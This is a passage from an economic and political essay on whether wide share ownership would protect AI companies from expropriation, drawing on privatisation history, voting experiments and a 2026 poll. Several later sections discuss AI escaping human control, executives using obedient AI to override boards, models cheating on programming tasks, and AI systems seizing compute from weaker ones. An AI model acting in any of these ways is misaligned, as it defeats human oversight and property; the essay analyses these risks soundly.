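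Suppose a voter would gain $3,000 from the left's programme, which would also cut share prices by 30%. If she owns $5,000 of shares, she loses $1,500 on them and still votes left. If she owns more than $10,000, she loses more than $3,000 and votes right.

The government usually can't reserve shares for middle-income voters, so it sells the shares below their value and limits how many each buyer gets. As Biais and Perotti explained in *Machiavellian Underpricing* (1998), an earlier version of the paper, the discount has to be larger in more unequal countries, where these voters have more to gain from redistribution. In extreme cases the government gives the shares away. Free shares also prevent a self-fulfilling belief, in which people don't buy shares because they expect the left to win, and the left then wins because they didn't buy. The policy works only if voters still own their shares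 at the election, but many people who received shares in past privatisations sold them early.

The strategy fails if the government first has to give so much to insiders that too little is left for voters, or if inequality is extreme. AI companies come close to meeting both conditions. Founders, employees and early investors already own most of the shares, while individuals bought only about 1% of Anthropic in its IPO. American share ownership overall is also very unequal. Governments don't own the AI companies, so they would have to buy or take shares before giving any to voters.

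### Do new shareholders vote differently?

Shareholders tend to be more right-wing than other people, but this may be because right-wing people are more likely to buy shares. Kaustia and Torstila (2011) found in *Stock market aversion?* that moderate left-wing voters in Finland were 17–20% less likely to own shares than moderate right-wing voters, after accounting for income, wealth and education. To learn whether owning shares changes people's politics, researchers need to study people who acquired them for reasons unrelated to their politics.

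Before Israel's 2015 election, Jha and Shayo (2019), in *Valuing Peace*, randomly chose 1,036 of 1,345 Jewish Israeli voters to receive shares, or money to buy them, worth $50 or $100. Participants could trade once a week for up to seven weeks. About 31% of those chosen voted for left-wing parties, which wanted to restart peace talks, compared with 25% of the control group. Right-wing parties got 31% of the vote among those chosen and 36% in the control group. A survey a year later still found an effect on how people intended to vote.

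This is a large effect for such a small gift, but self-interest doesn't seem to explain it. Jha and Shayo cashed out a third of the participants just before the election, and the effect on them was at least as strong even though they had no experimental shares left to protect. Following the markets seems to have made people think more about the economic cost of conflict. It did not measurably change their views on whether the government should own industries, the question closest to seizing an AI company. Jha and Shayo add that larger stakes might still affect votes through self-interest.

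A similar experiment in England measured economic opinions in more detail. Margalit and Shayo, in *How Markets Shape Values and Political Preferences*, studied 2,700 adults and had 1,560 of them invest £50 over six weeks. According to the researchers' summary on VoxEU, investing moved people to the right on issues such as inequality and redistribution, by 9–12% of the gap between Labour and Conservative voters. People who traded real shares with real money also moved right on taxation and market regulation. Trading with pretend money had no detectable effect. These opinions are more closely related to support for seizing companies, but someone can want lower taxes in general and still want the public to own half of OpenAI.

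In the late 1990s, three local telephone companies in Finland that were jointly owned by their customers converted the customers' stakes into listed shares. About 120,000 people became shareholders this way without deciding to invest. In *Stock Ownership and Political Behavior* (2013), Kaustia, Knüpfer and Torstila compared voting in these areas with voting elsewhere. The 2016 journal version estimates that the conversions raised the right-of-centre vote by 1.7 to 2.7 percentage points.

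The shares from one customer's stake were worth between €262 and €3,088 on the first day of trading. But the customers had already owned part of the same companies, so they had little new property to protect, and no party was threatening to take the shares. Kaustia and colleagues suggest that owning listed shares made them pay more attention to economic issues and see politics more as investors do.

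### What happened in Britain

Britain's privatisations are a closer test, because the Labour Party did threaten the new shareholders' gains. Its 1983 manifesto promised to take privatised companies back and pay no more than the government had sold them for. By 1987, after millions of people had bought shares in British Telecom and British Gas, Labour was offering to exchange those shares for new tradable securities. By 1997, it had largely given up on renationalisation. Biais and Perotti's model would predict this retreat, though Labour also moved towards the centre on many other issues after losing four elections.

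Studies of individual voters provide little evidence that buying shares changes how people vote. Anthony Heath and colleagues concluded in *Understanding Political Change* (1991) that people who bought shares in privatised companies were mostly more Conservative to begin with, and that the purchase had little effect on their vote. Surveys that followed people in Britain and the United States between the early 1980s and the mid-2000s also show no sign that investing changed which party they supported.

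Having millions of shareholders did not protect the companies from a special tax either. In 1997, the new Labour government took about £5.2 billion from the privatised utilities. It multiplied each company's average annual profit in the first four years after privatisation by nine, subtracted the price at which the state had sold the company, and took 23% of the difference. If the state had sold a company for £1 billion and it then earned £200 million a year, it would owe 23% of £800 million, or £184 million. Labour had announced the tax before the election and won by a landslide.

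### The poll on taking half of AI companies' stock

In July 2026, news sites reported that most Americans supported transferring half of AI companies' stock to the public (for example, Stanciuc, 2026, *69% of Americans back public ownership of big AI firms*). The 69% figure comes from a survey that Verasight, a commercial polling company, ran on 18 and 19 June. Verasight names no outside client for the survey.

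Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) asked 849 adults about a senator's bill to make AI companies "transfer 50% of their stock to a fund owned by the American public", and 69% supported it. Another 841 people got the same question with Sanders's name in it, and 64% supported it. The difference could be due to chance, since the margin of error for each group is about four points.

The wording probably raised support. The question described a transfer, not a tax or a seizure, and did not mention that existing owners, including many ordinary savers, would get no compensation. It also had no "don't know" option. When Verasight asked in the same survey whether the government or AI companies should have the final say on safety, 35% chose "I'm not sure". Only 21% strongly supported the stock transfer, and some of the 48% who somewhat supported it may have had no real opinion.

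Even so, the poll gives little sign that shareholders will defend AI companies. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) reports that support for the plan was largely even across income levels, although people with higher incomes are much more likely to own shares. If owning shares made people much more protective of companies, we would expect clearly lower support among them. But many shareholders may not have realised that the plan would cost them money, and they would learn this from a campaign against the bill.

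The effects in the experiments are small compared with the majority that supports the transfer. About 42% of American adults own no stock. If giving them shares lowered their support for the transfer by 10 points, total support would fall by about four points, to 65%.

### When a small shareholder gains from seizure

Even a well-informed shareholder might support seizure, because she could gain from it. Sanders's office values his fund at $7 trillion, so the companies together are worth about $14 trillion, or $40,900 for each American. Call this an equal stake. Suppose a voter's own AI shares are worth a fraction *a* of an equal stake. The government takes a fraction *t* of every owner's shares without compensation, which American courts might not allow, and divides them equally. The seizure also destroys a fraction *d* of the companies' value, perhaps because investors and researchers leave.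 Her holding then changes from *a* to

(1 − *d*) × [(1 − *t*)*a* + *t*]

Someone with $4,090 of AI shares has *a* = 0.1. If the government takes half of the companies and no value is lost, she ends up with 0.55 of an equal stake, or about $22,500. She would be worse off only if the seizure destroyed more than 82% of the companies' value.

The table repeats this calculation for other shareholders. The last column assumes that a voter values a dollar in a public fund at only 50 cents, because she can't sell her part of the fund and politicians decide what it pays.

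| Her own AI shares | Fraction of an equal stake | Loss of value at which she stops gaining | The same, if she discounts the fund by half |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | 5% | 90% | 82% |
| $4,100 | 10% | 82% | 67% |
| $10,200 | 25% | 60% | 33% |
| $20,500 | 50% | 33% | Any loss |
| $40,900 | 100% | Any loss | She loses in every case |

Most Americans are near the top of this table. If a fifth of everyone's stock is in AI companies, the Federal Reserve's figures imply that the poorer half of Americans own an average of about $440 of AI shares each, and the next 40% own about $11,000 each. These figures leave out workplace retirement plans, but even if the next 40% owned all the stock in those plans, they would have only about $25,000 each. So the poorer half would gain from almost any seizure, and most of the next 40% would gain unless it did serious damage.

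A rise in AI share prices increases the amount she could gain but leaves these percentages unchanged, because everyone's shares rise in the same proportion. If she holds a tenth of an equal stake, she gains $18,400 when the government takes half of the companies at today's values and no value is lost. If AI shares rise tenfold first, she gains $184,000. She might refuse the smaller sum because she dislikes confiscation or worries that the government will take her house next, but accept the larger one.

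The government could also win over small shareholders by taking only large holdings. If it exempted everyone's first $100,000 of AI shares, most people would keep all their shares and receive part of the fund as well. Biais and Perotti's mechanism depends on the left's policies hurting small owners along with large ones. Sanders's bill would hurt both, because new shares dilute every shareholder, but a tax on very large fortunes would mostly spare small owners.

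### Do wealthy shareholders make better defenders?

Bostrom relies partly on powerful shareholders, who would have personal reasons to oppose expropriation. The best evidence for this comes from seventeenth-century England. *Financial Asset Holdings and Political Attitudes* (Jha, 2015) uses the biographies of 1,842 members of Parliament to study why many turned against King Charles I. English companies had begun selling shares in overseas trade, which the king had broad powers to control and tax. Jha says in an interview (Kinni, 2015, *Saumitra Jha*) that overseas customs grew from about 5% of the Crown's revenue in 1552 to more than half on the eve of the Civil War in 1642.

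About 23% of the MPs who served between 1575 and 1630 invested in these companies. Jha used the fact that some MPs could legally sign share contracts when the companies were selling and others could not to separate the effect of owning shares from differences in who bought them. He found that owning shares made MPs about 20 percentage points more likely to support Parliament's supremacy over the king. Share ownership mainly changed the minds of moderates who had no previous interest in trade.

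This case resembles the seizure of an AI company more than the modern experiments do, because the shareholders were resisting a government that took their companies' gains. But they were legislators who could act on their opinions, and their side had to win a civil war. The result supports Bostrom's hope about powerful shareholders much more than the hope that millions of small ones will have the same effect.

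Large investors can also get results more peacefully. In 2001, the British government pushed the rail company Railtrack into insolvency proceedings and said that taxpayers would not compensate its shareholders. Large investors objected and warned that they would charge more to finance other public projects. The next year, the government backed a deal that paid shareholders about £2.50 a share. Small shareholders benefited too, but many of them sued the government for more and lost.

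However, wealthy owners also give voters a reason to want seizure. In a press release, Senator Bernie Sanders's office promises control over AI to "the American People, Not Oligarchs". Voters may be even less sympathetic if politicians own shares in the companies they regulate, and members of both parties in Congress have proposed banning legislators from trading individual stocks. Wealthy owners might also protect only themselves, for instance by lobbying for a special exemption.

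### Foreign shareholders can't vote

Foreign ownership protects companies less from seizure, because a government can take foreigners' shares without taking anything from its own voters. If foreigners owned 20% of the companies worth $14 trillion, seizing only their shares would bring in $2.8 trillion, or about $8,200 for each American.

Argentina did something similar in 2012, when it took 51% of the oil company YPF. All of these shares came from the Spanish company Repsol, and the other shareholders kept theirs. The lower house of Congress approved the seizure by 207 votes to 32. Two years later, Repsol accepted $5 billion in bonds as compensation, less than half of what it had demanded.

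If the US seized an AI company, a country whose pension fund lost billions could retaliate by seizing American property or raising tariffs, and the US would have more to fear if many countries owned shares. But the American property these countries could seize might not grow in value as fast as the AI companies. Although selling shares to foreigners spreads the gains more widely, it may therefore make seizure more tempting, especially if the foreigners come from a rival country.

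### How large and how equal the stakes must be

Suppose the public receives 5% of the AI companies, the share Altman reportedly suggested donating, and divides it equally. Each American would have 5% of what an equal split of the whole companies would give them. A voter with no other AI shares would still gain if the government seized half of the companies, unless the seizure destroyed more than 90% of the companies' value.

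If the public already owned half of the companies, as under Sanders's plan, a second transfer of the same kind would raise its stake to three quarters. Voters would gain unless the transfer destroyed more than a third of the companies' value. So voters' self-interest substantially protects the remaining owners only once the public holds about half of the companies. A quarter might be enough if voters expected seizure to do great damage or did not trust the government to pay them.

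The shares also have to be spread evenly, because elections depend on the typical voter, whose stake can be far below the average. If the public owned half of the companies but the richest tenth held 90% of that half, everyone else would have, on average, less than 6% of an equal share of all the companies.

Alaska's equal oil dividend is some evidence that people with equal stakes will defend them. In a 1999 advisory vote, more than 80% of voters opposed using some of the oil fund's earnings to balance the budget. After Governor Walker cut the dividend, voters elected a governor who had promised to restore it in full. These voters were defending their own payments, though, which is different from defending the billions that belong to an AI company's founders.

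Smaller stakes could still change some votes by changing how people think about companies, as in the Israeli and English experiments. An account that people check and trade in seems more promising for this than a national fund they rarely think about. An effect of a few percentage points could decide a close vote on an AI tax, but it would not stop a seizure that two thirds of voters wanted.

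## Would and should ownership claims survive an extreme rise in value?

Votes protect shareholders only while elected governments can control AI companies. AI that makes those companies worth most of the world's wealth might also let the people who control it ignore governments, or it might escape human control. Shareholders would then need someone able and willing to honour their claims. Even if their claims were secure, honouring them in full might not be fair.

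### What makes a share worth anything

A share is an entry in a record. It pays because directors expect a court to act against them if they cheat, and because the court can send the police if they ignore it. All of this depends on people who can refuse to cooperate. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, a staff revolt helped bring him back. If AI systems did the work of the staff, the police and the army, the outcome would depend on whom those systems obeyed. A chief executive whom they obeyed could stay in office after the board dismissed him and stop paying dividends.

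Small shareholders could lose everything even if the AI does exactly what its developers want. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that the first project to build AGI must decide whose instructions the AI ultimately follows, and that the obvious choice is the project's own governing body. If the AI then quickly leads to superintelligence, the project might automate over 99% of the economy, build an army and disarm other countries without bloodshed, which would in effect make it a world government. In a private company, the chief executive might outwit the board and the largest shareholders, make a deal with them or stop listening to them.

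Forethought thinks a company is less likely to end up in this position than a government project, because the company's home government starts with far more military power and would probably step in. But shareholders would then face the risk of state seizure. The note is work in progress, and Forethought acknowledges that nobody knows how fast or how concentrated the advance would be.

An AI outside human control would have even less reason to pay dividends. It could use everything for its own goals instead of giving the gains to people who might later replace it. Even if it respected the letter of contract law, it could probably persuade people to sign their property away. An AI that cared about everyone's welfare might see no reason to preserve the distribution of wealth that happened to exist when its developers built it. The blogger Scott Alexander mentions in *It's Still Easier To Imagine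 The End Of The World* that AI might change the world so much that normal property relations "lose all meaning".

The risk that nobody will honour shares makes them worse insurance against lost wages. In the earlier example, a company has a 10% chance of being worth $91 billion and otherwise ends up worth $1 billion. If shareholders have only an even chance of keeping their claims in the boom, the company's average value to them, in billions, falls from 10 to

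0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 × 91 = 5.45

At that price, $1,000 of shares pays about $16,700 if the boom comes and the claims survive. The low price compensates buyers on average, but it doesn't help a worker who loses her wages in the boom and then finds that her shares are void.

### Why property might last anyway

Existing institutions might survive because nobody has the time or the opportunity to replace them. AI companies publish specifications that generally require their models to obey the law. An executive who wanted a model to serve him personally would have to change its training without colleagues or the government finding out, and might go to prison if caught. However, models do not follow their specifications reliably (they sometimes cheat on programming tasks), and an executive could fill the important posts with loyal people over several years. A whole company might also train its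 AI to favour the company over others.

Property also helps people work together even if they don't trust or like each other. Guive Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, asks why the other 49 American states don't take Alaska's roughly $1 trillion of non-federal property. They could change the constitution and would easily win a war. He thinks the main reason is that everyone else would wonder who was next and stop investing. He cites Soviet Russia between 1918 and 1921, when the Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation and requisitioned crops. In an interview, he says industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%.

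The Russian figures overstate the effect of expropriation because the country was also fighting a civil war. Governments have often taken particular companies or imposed very high taxes without destroying their economies, as Argentina did when it took a majority stake in YPF. So the Alaska argument gives good reason to expect some form of property to survive, but shareholders in the few most valuable companies could still lose their shares.

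Trammell and Ho offer a different reason for optimism. Nearly every rich country already pays large sums to people whose work has little market value, including disabled and elderly people. A rich person who evades taxes faces a legal system that other rich people fund, and those people keep paying their taxes partly because they would face the same penalties if they stopped. In principle, this could continue after nobody needs human labour. But pensions are a weak precedent, because pensioners vote and most workers expect to grow old, while the owners of superintelligent AI might not expect ever to need a payment from anyone.

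Together, these arguments suggest that shares are safer if AI develops gradually and many companies and governments keep some power, which favours OGI-N over OGI-1. A single company with a long lead offers its shareholders the largest possible gain, but it is also the most likely to become strong enough to ignore them.

### Could owners switch off their machines?

People who live on dividends can't go on strike, which worries supporters of wider ownership because strikes may be part of the reason ordinary people have political power. As Trammell and Ho describe the argument in their essay for the research organisation Epoch AI, employers needed skilled workers after the Industrial Revolution, and the spread of cities and literacy helped those workers organise. Governments that refused them the vote risked losing their labour. If machines take over the work, payments to the public may continue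 only as long as the machines' controllers choose to make them.

The essay therefore arranges proposals by how much control they give citizens over the machines that produce their income. The last column of the table below adds what could stop the payments.

| Arrangement | What citizens control | What could stop the payments |
|---|---|---|
| Donations by the owners of AI | Nothing | The donors change their minds |
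| Universal basic income | Their votes for a government that taxes and regulates companies | The government repeals it or can't collect the tax |
| Public wealth fund | Their votes for a government that is also a shareholder | Officials keep or redirect the money |
| Shares in each person's name | Their own shareholder votes and dividends | Courts no longer enforce the claim |
| Personal shares with kill switches | The means to shut down some of the machines | Somebody disables the switches |

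A fund or a shareholder can still receive dividends after a company moves abroad, but a government may lose the tax. The ranking is only approximate, since a public fund that votes all its shares together might influence companies more than millions of people voting separately would.

Under the last arrangement, each citizen would legally own some valuable equipment, fitted with a device that lets her direct, shut down or even destroy it. This differs from Bostrom's shared veto, which foreign governments would hold. Milder options include giving minority shareholders a veto over certain changes in company policy. Trammell and Ho present kill switches mainly to show how far the principle could go, and warn that a badly designed system for destroying critical infrastructure would be immensely dangerous.

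They also doubt the premise, since they see no law of nature that would end support for people who don't work. Even if control makes people safer, the state could give them cash and let them decide whether to buy voting shares or something else, such as a family farm. But this could fail if each person waits for others to pay for the protection.

A strike by machine owners would also be weaker than a strike by workers. A few hundred engineers can stop a power grid because the equipment needs them. But if machines can replace one another, turning some off leaves the rest running. If each citizen could switch off an equal share of half the country's machines, a strike by a tenth of citizens would stop 5% of the machines, and the strikers would lose their own income from them. To threaten the rest of the economy, they would need switches on equipment that is hard to replace, where an accident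 or a hacker could do the most harm.

Trammell and Patel note that power can come from the ability to destroy things as well as from being needed for production. AI may give more people this ability, for instance by helping them engineer a virus. They hope society can find a way to share enough power to give everyone a say in the laws without letting anyone bring down the world, but nobody has yet designed such a system.

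### Would AI systems with property protect ours?

Another proposal is to give AI systems property, so that they have something to lose if property rights collapse. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that current law puts humans and AI systems in a prisoner's dilemma. Both sides would be better off at peace than at war, but each does better by disempowering the other, whatever the other side does. If AI systems could make contracts, own property and sue for damage, the two sides could make many small trades, and a side that attacked would lose the future ones.

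In a simplified version of this argument, an AI gains *g* a year from trading with humans and values each year's gain at a fraction *δ* of the previous year's. Continued trade is then worth

*g* / (1 − *δ*)

With *g* at $1 trillion and *δ* at 0.95, that comes to $20 trillion, so the AI would rather trade than seize $15 trillion. But if human labour loses most of its value and *g* falls to $100 billion, trade is worth only $2 trillion and the AI does better by attacking. This version therefore protects people least when AI can do all their work.

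Assadi, who works for a company that sells training environments to AI developers, tries to avoid this problem. In his proposal, AI systems with lasting goals could earn wages and own shares, land and bonds. They would respect human property, even if they never hired a human, because they would need secure property among themselves. An AI that is productive now might expect newer models to make it obsolete. If the productive AI systems agreed to take the property of everyone who had stopped being useful, it could later lose its own property the same way.

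Daniel Filan, who interviews Assadi in *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (Filan, 2026), is not convinced. He suggests that AI systems could exclude humans and still protect everyone who produces something, and that some systems might never become obsolete if they can keep upgrading themselves. Assadi answers that people might then be able to upgrade too. Filan also imagines that the best systems do 60% of the work and weaker ones do 40%. The weaker systems might strike if they felt threatened, but the stronger ones could take over the weaker systems' computers and run more copies of themselves. Assadi thinks the weaker systems could threaten to destroy the computers first.

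Assadi accepts that his argument fails if one AI quickly becomes far more powerful than everyone else, because it would not need anyone's cooperation. He puts the chance of a software-only explosion in AI capabilities at 5–10%. Forethought calls an intelligence explosion "fairly likely", though it may mean a broader kind. Assadi's most worrying historical case is Tasmania, where nineteenth-century British settlers took all the land from a people who had much simpler technology and no authorities to negotiate with. He expects AI to become part of human society more gradually than that.

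The proposal would also directly reduce shareholders' income, because companies earn less if the AI systems they built keep their wages. Assadi suggests that a company could train its AI to hand over its earnings willingly, or could claim a share of them. If the company received 10%, its shareholders would get a tenth of the income they now hope for. Filan objects that anyone who can train an AI to give its money away can probably train it to behave well in general, so giving the AI property rights would do little for human safety. Assadi replies that later generations of AI may drift away from the values of the first.

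People would also have to respect the property of AI systems, and a government that found it hard to leave $100 trillion with human shareholders would find it harder to leave that much with AI systems. If AI systems gained political power, they could honour every human title to property and still tax away most of its value.

### Should the winners keep everything?

Even if shareholders' claims survive, some people think shareholders don't deserve such large gains. Wei Dai objects to OGI rewarding people who made a catastrophe more likely. He says he turned down an invitation to invest in Anthropic's first round, at a valuation of about $1 billion, because he did not want to add to that risk. By November 2026 the company was worth over a thousand times as much, although new share issues would have diluted his stake.

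Bostrom replies that the economy in general doesn't reward people according to whether they make such catastrophes more or less likely. He thinks that because early investors followed the existing rules, the default should be not to confiscate their gains afterwards. According to Algon's summary of the exchange, Bostrom considers praise and condemnation better tools for judging their conduct.

The presumption is reasonable, but it justifies less protection than OGI would give shareholders. People who bought AI shares under existing law knew that Congress could raise taxes on their profits, even to very high rates. Respecting their expectations therefore means leaving that risk in place. A new guarantee against confiscatory taxes would give them something they had not paid for, so it would need another justification, such as encouraging investment or preventing conflict.

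Society could also discourage dangerous conduct in advance. The economist Robin Hanson has suggested that the owner of an AI that causes certain kinds of harm should pay damages of

*D* = (*M* + *H*) × *F*<sup>*N*</sup>

where *H* is the harm and *N* counts how many of eight warning signs contributed to it, such as deliberate deception or an AI fighting its owners for control. Lawmakers would choose *M* and *F*. If *M* and *H* are both $1 billion, *F* is 2 and four warning signs are present, the company owes $32 billion. This would make risky companies less profitable without changing the rules afterwards. However, it would only punish accidents that leave someone alive to sue.

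Luck weakens the moral claim to an extreme gain too. Nobody knows which AI company will win, and many early investors backed start-ups that failed. Investors need a chance of large gains to make up for these losses, but those gains need not be unlimited. If someone invests $1 million for a 1% chance of $200 million, her expected payoff is $2 million. She would still break even on average if the law let her keep only $100 million. Society could therefore take a good deal of the largest gains without making the investment unprofitable, provided investors knew the rule beforehand.

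The people who wrote the text and made the images in the training data have a different kind of claim, since most of them received nothing for their contribution. But each person's contribution made little difference and would be very hard to measure. Paying by the word would reward prolific writers and give almost nothing to people who have never used the internet. The claim is therefore a better argument for a payment to everyone than for individual royalties.

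People who never had a chance to buy have the strongest case. According to Trammell and Patel, about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own. Children and people not yet born could not have bought shares. Today, someone who misses one opportunity can still save from her wages, and poor countries can catch up by importing equipment and making their workers more productive. Full automation would end both, and a person without capital and her children would then have no ordinary way to acquire any.

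The usual practical argument for letting people keep large gains, that society needs to reward human effort and enterprise, would also be weaker once machines do all the work. Trammell and Patel add that people tend to see income from inherited capital as less just than income from work. They expect both factors to make redistribution easier, as long as democracy survives.

### Full protection, bounded taxes or a fresh division

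Suppose the shares of AI companies rise from $1 trillion to $100 trillion. The table compares three rules, leaving out ordinary taxes. The last column shows what a 1% chance of this outcome is worth to the owners.

| Rule | Owners keep | Public receives | Value to owners of a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full protection | $100 trillion | Nothing extra | $1 trillion |
| 50% tax on value above $10 trillion | $55 trillion | $45 trillion | $0.55 trillion |
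| Equal division among everyone in the world | Almost nothing | Nearly $100 trillion | Almost nothing |

On paper, the tax would be worth about $5,500 to each person in the world, or about $132,000 to each American if the US kept it all. An equal division would give everyone about $12,200.

Fully protecting ownership claims gives investors the strongest reason to fund AI, but it also gives companies the strongest reason to race, because the winner keeps all the gains. Governments and voters who own no stake would have the most to gain from seizing or sabotaging the leading company.

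A bounded tax weakens all of these incentives. Owners would still receive $55 trillion, which should be enough to attract a lot of investment, and the government would have less to gain from a seizure. The foreign public would gain little unless the US shared the revenue, so the tax would do less to reassure rival states.

A fresh division of ownership would remove most of the financial reason to race if everyone trusted it to happen. It would also remove most of the reward for building companies that could become extremely valuable, and people who fear the technology might welcome that. But the race for military power would continue, and rival states would have no good reason to believe that the winner would share. Owners who expected to lose nearly everything would have years to lobby, move assets or take control of the government, and they might use their AI to prevent the division.

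The rules for dividing votes and payments could also cause conflict. Forethought warns that if an international AI project gave every person one vote, a country could gain power by rapidly creating new citizens, including digital ones. Equal payments per person would create the same incentive, so the parties would have to agree before the transition on a list of recipients or a fixed amount for each country. Forethought prefers fixed, weighted votes for member countries, under an arrangement they must renegotiate after a set number of years, as Intelsat's members did.

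A bounded tax seems the best of the three, especially if governments adopt it before anyone knows which company will win. Owners would then pay large amounts only in futures where they are very rich. If the gains are astronomical, even a very low rate would be enough. Bostrom calculates that someone who owned 1,000 galaxies could give every living person 10 solar systems by donating 0.1% of them. However, redistributing wealth would not by itself determine who holds power.

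Bostrom offers OGI only for the period before full superintelligence, but investors want its property guarantee to hold when their shares are worth the most, which may be just when that period ends. A permanent guarantee, however, could leave a few owners powerful enough to block any later reform. Governments could reduce this conflict by promising from the start to let people keep their shares, cap special taxes, and renegotiate control of the companies on a set date. Small shareholders could then plan for the largest tax they might face, and founders would know that their extra votes might not last.
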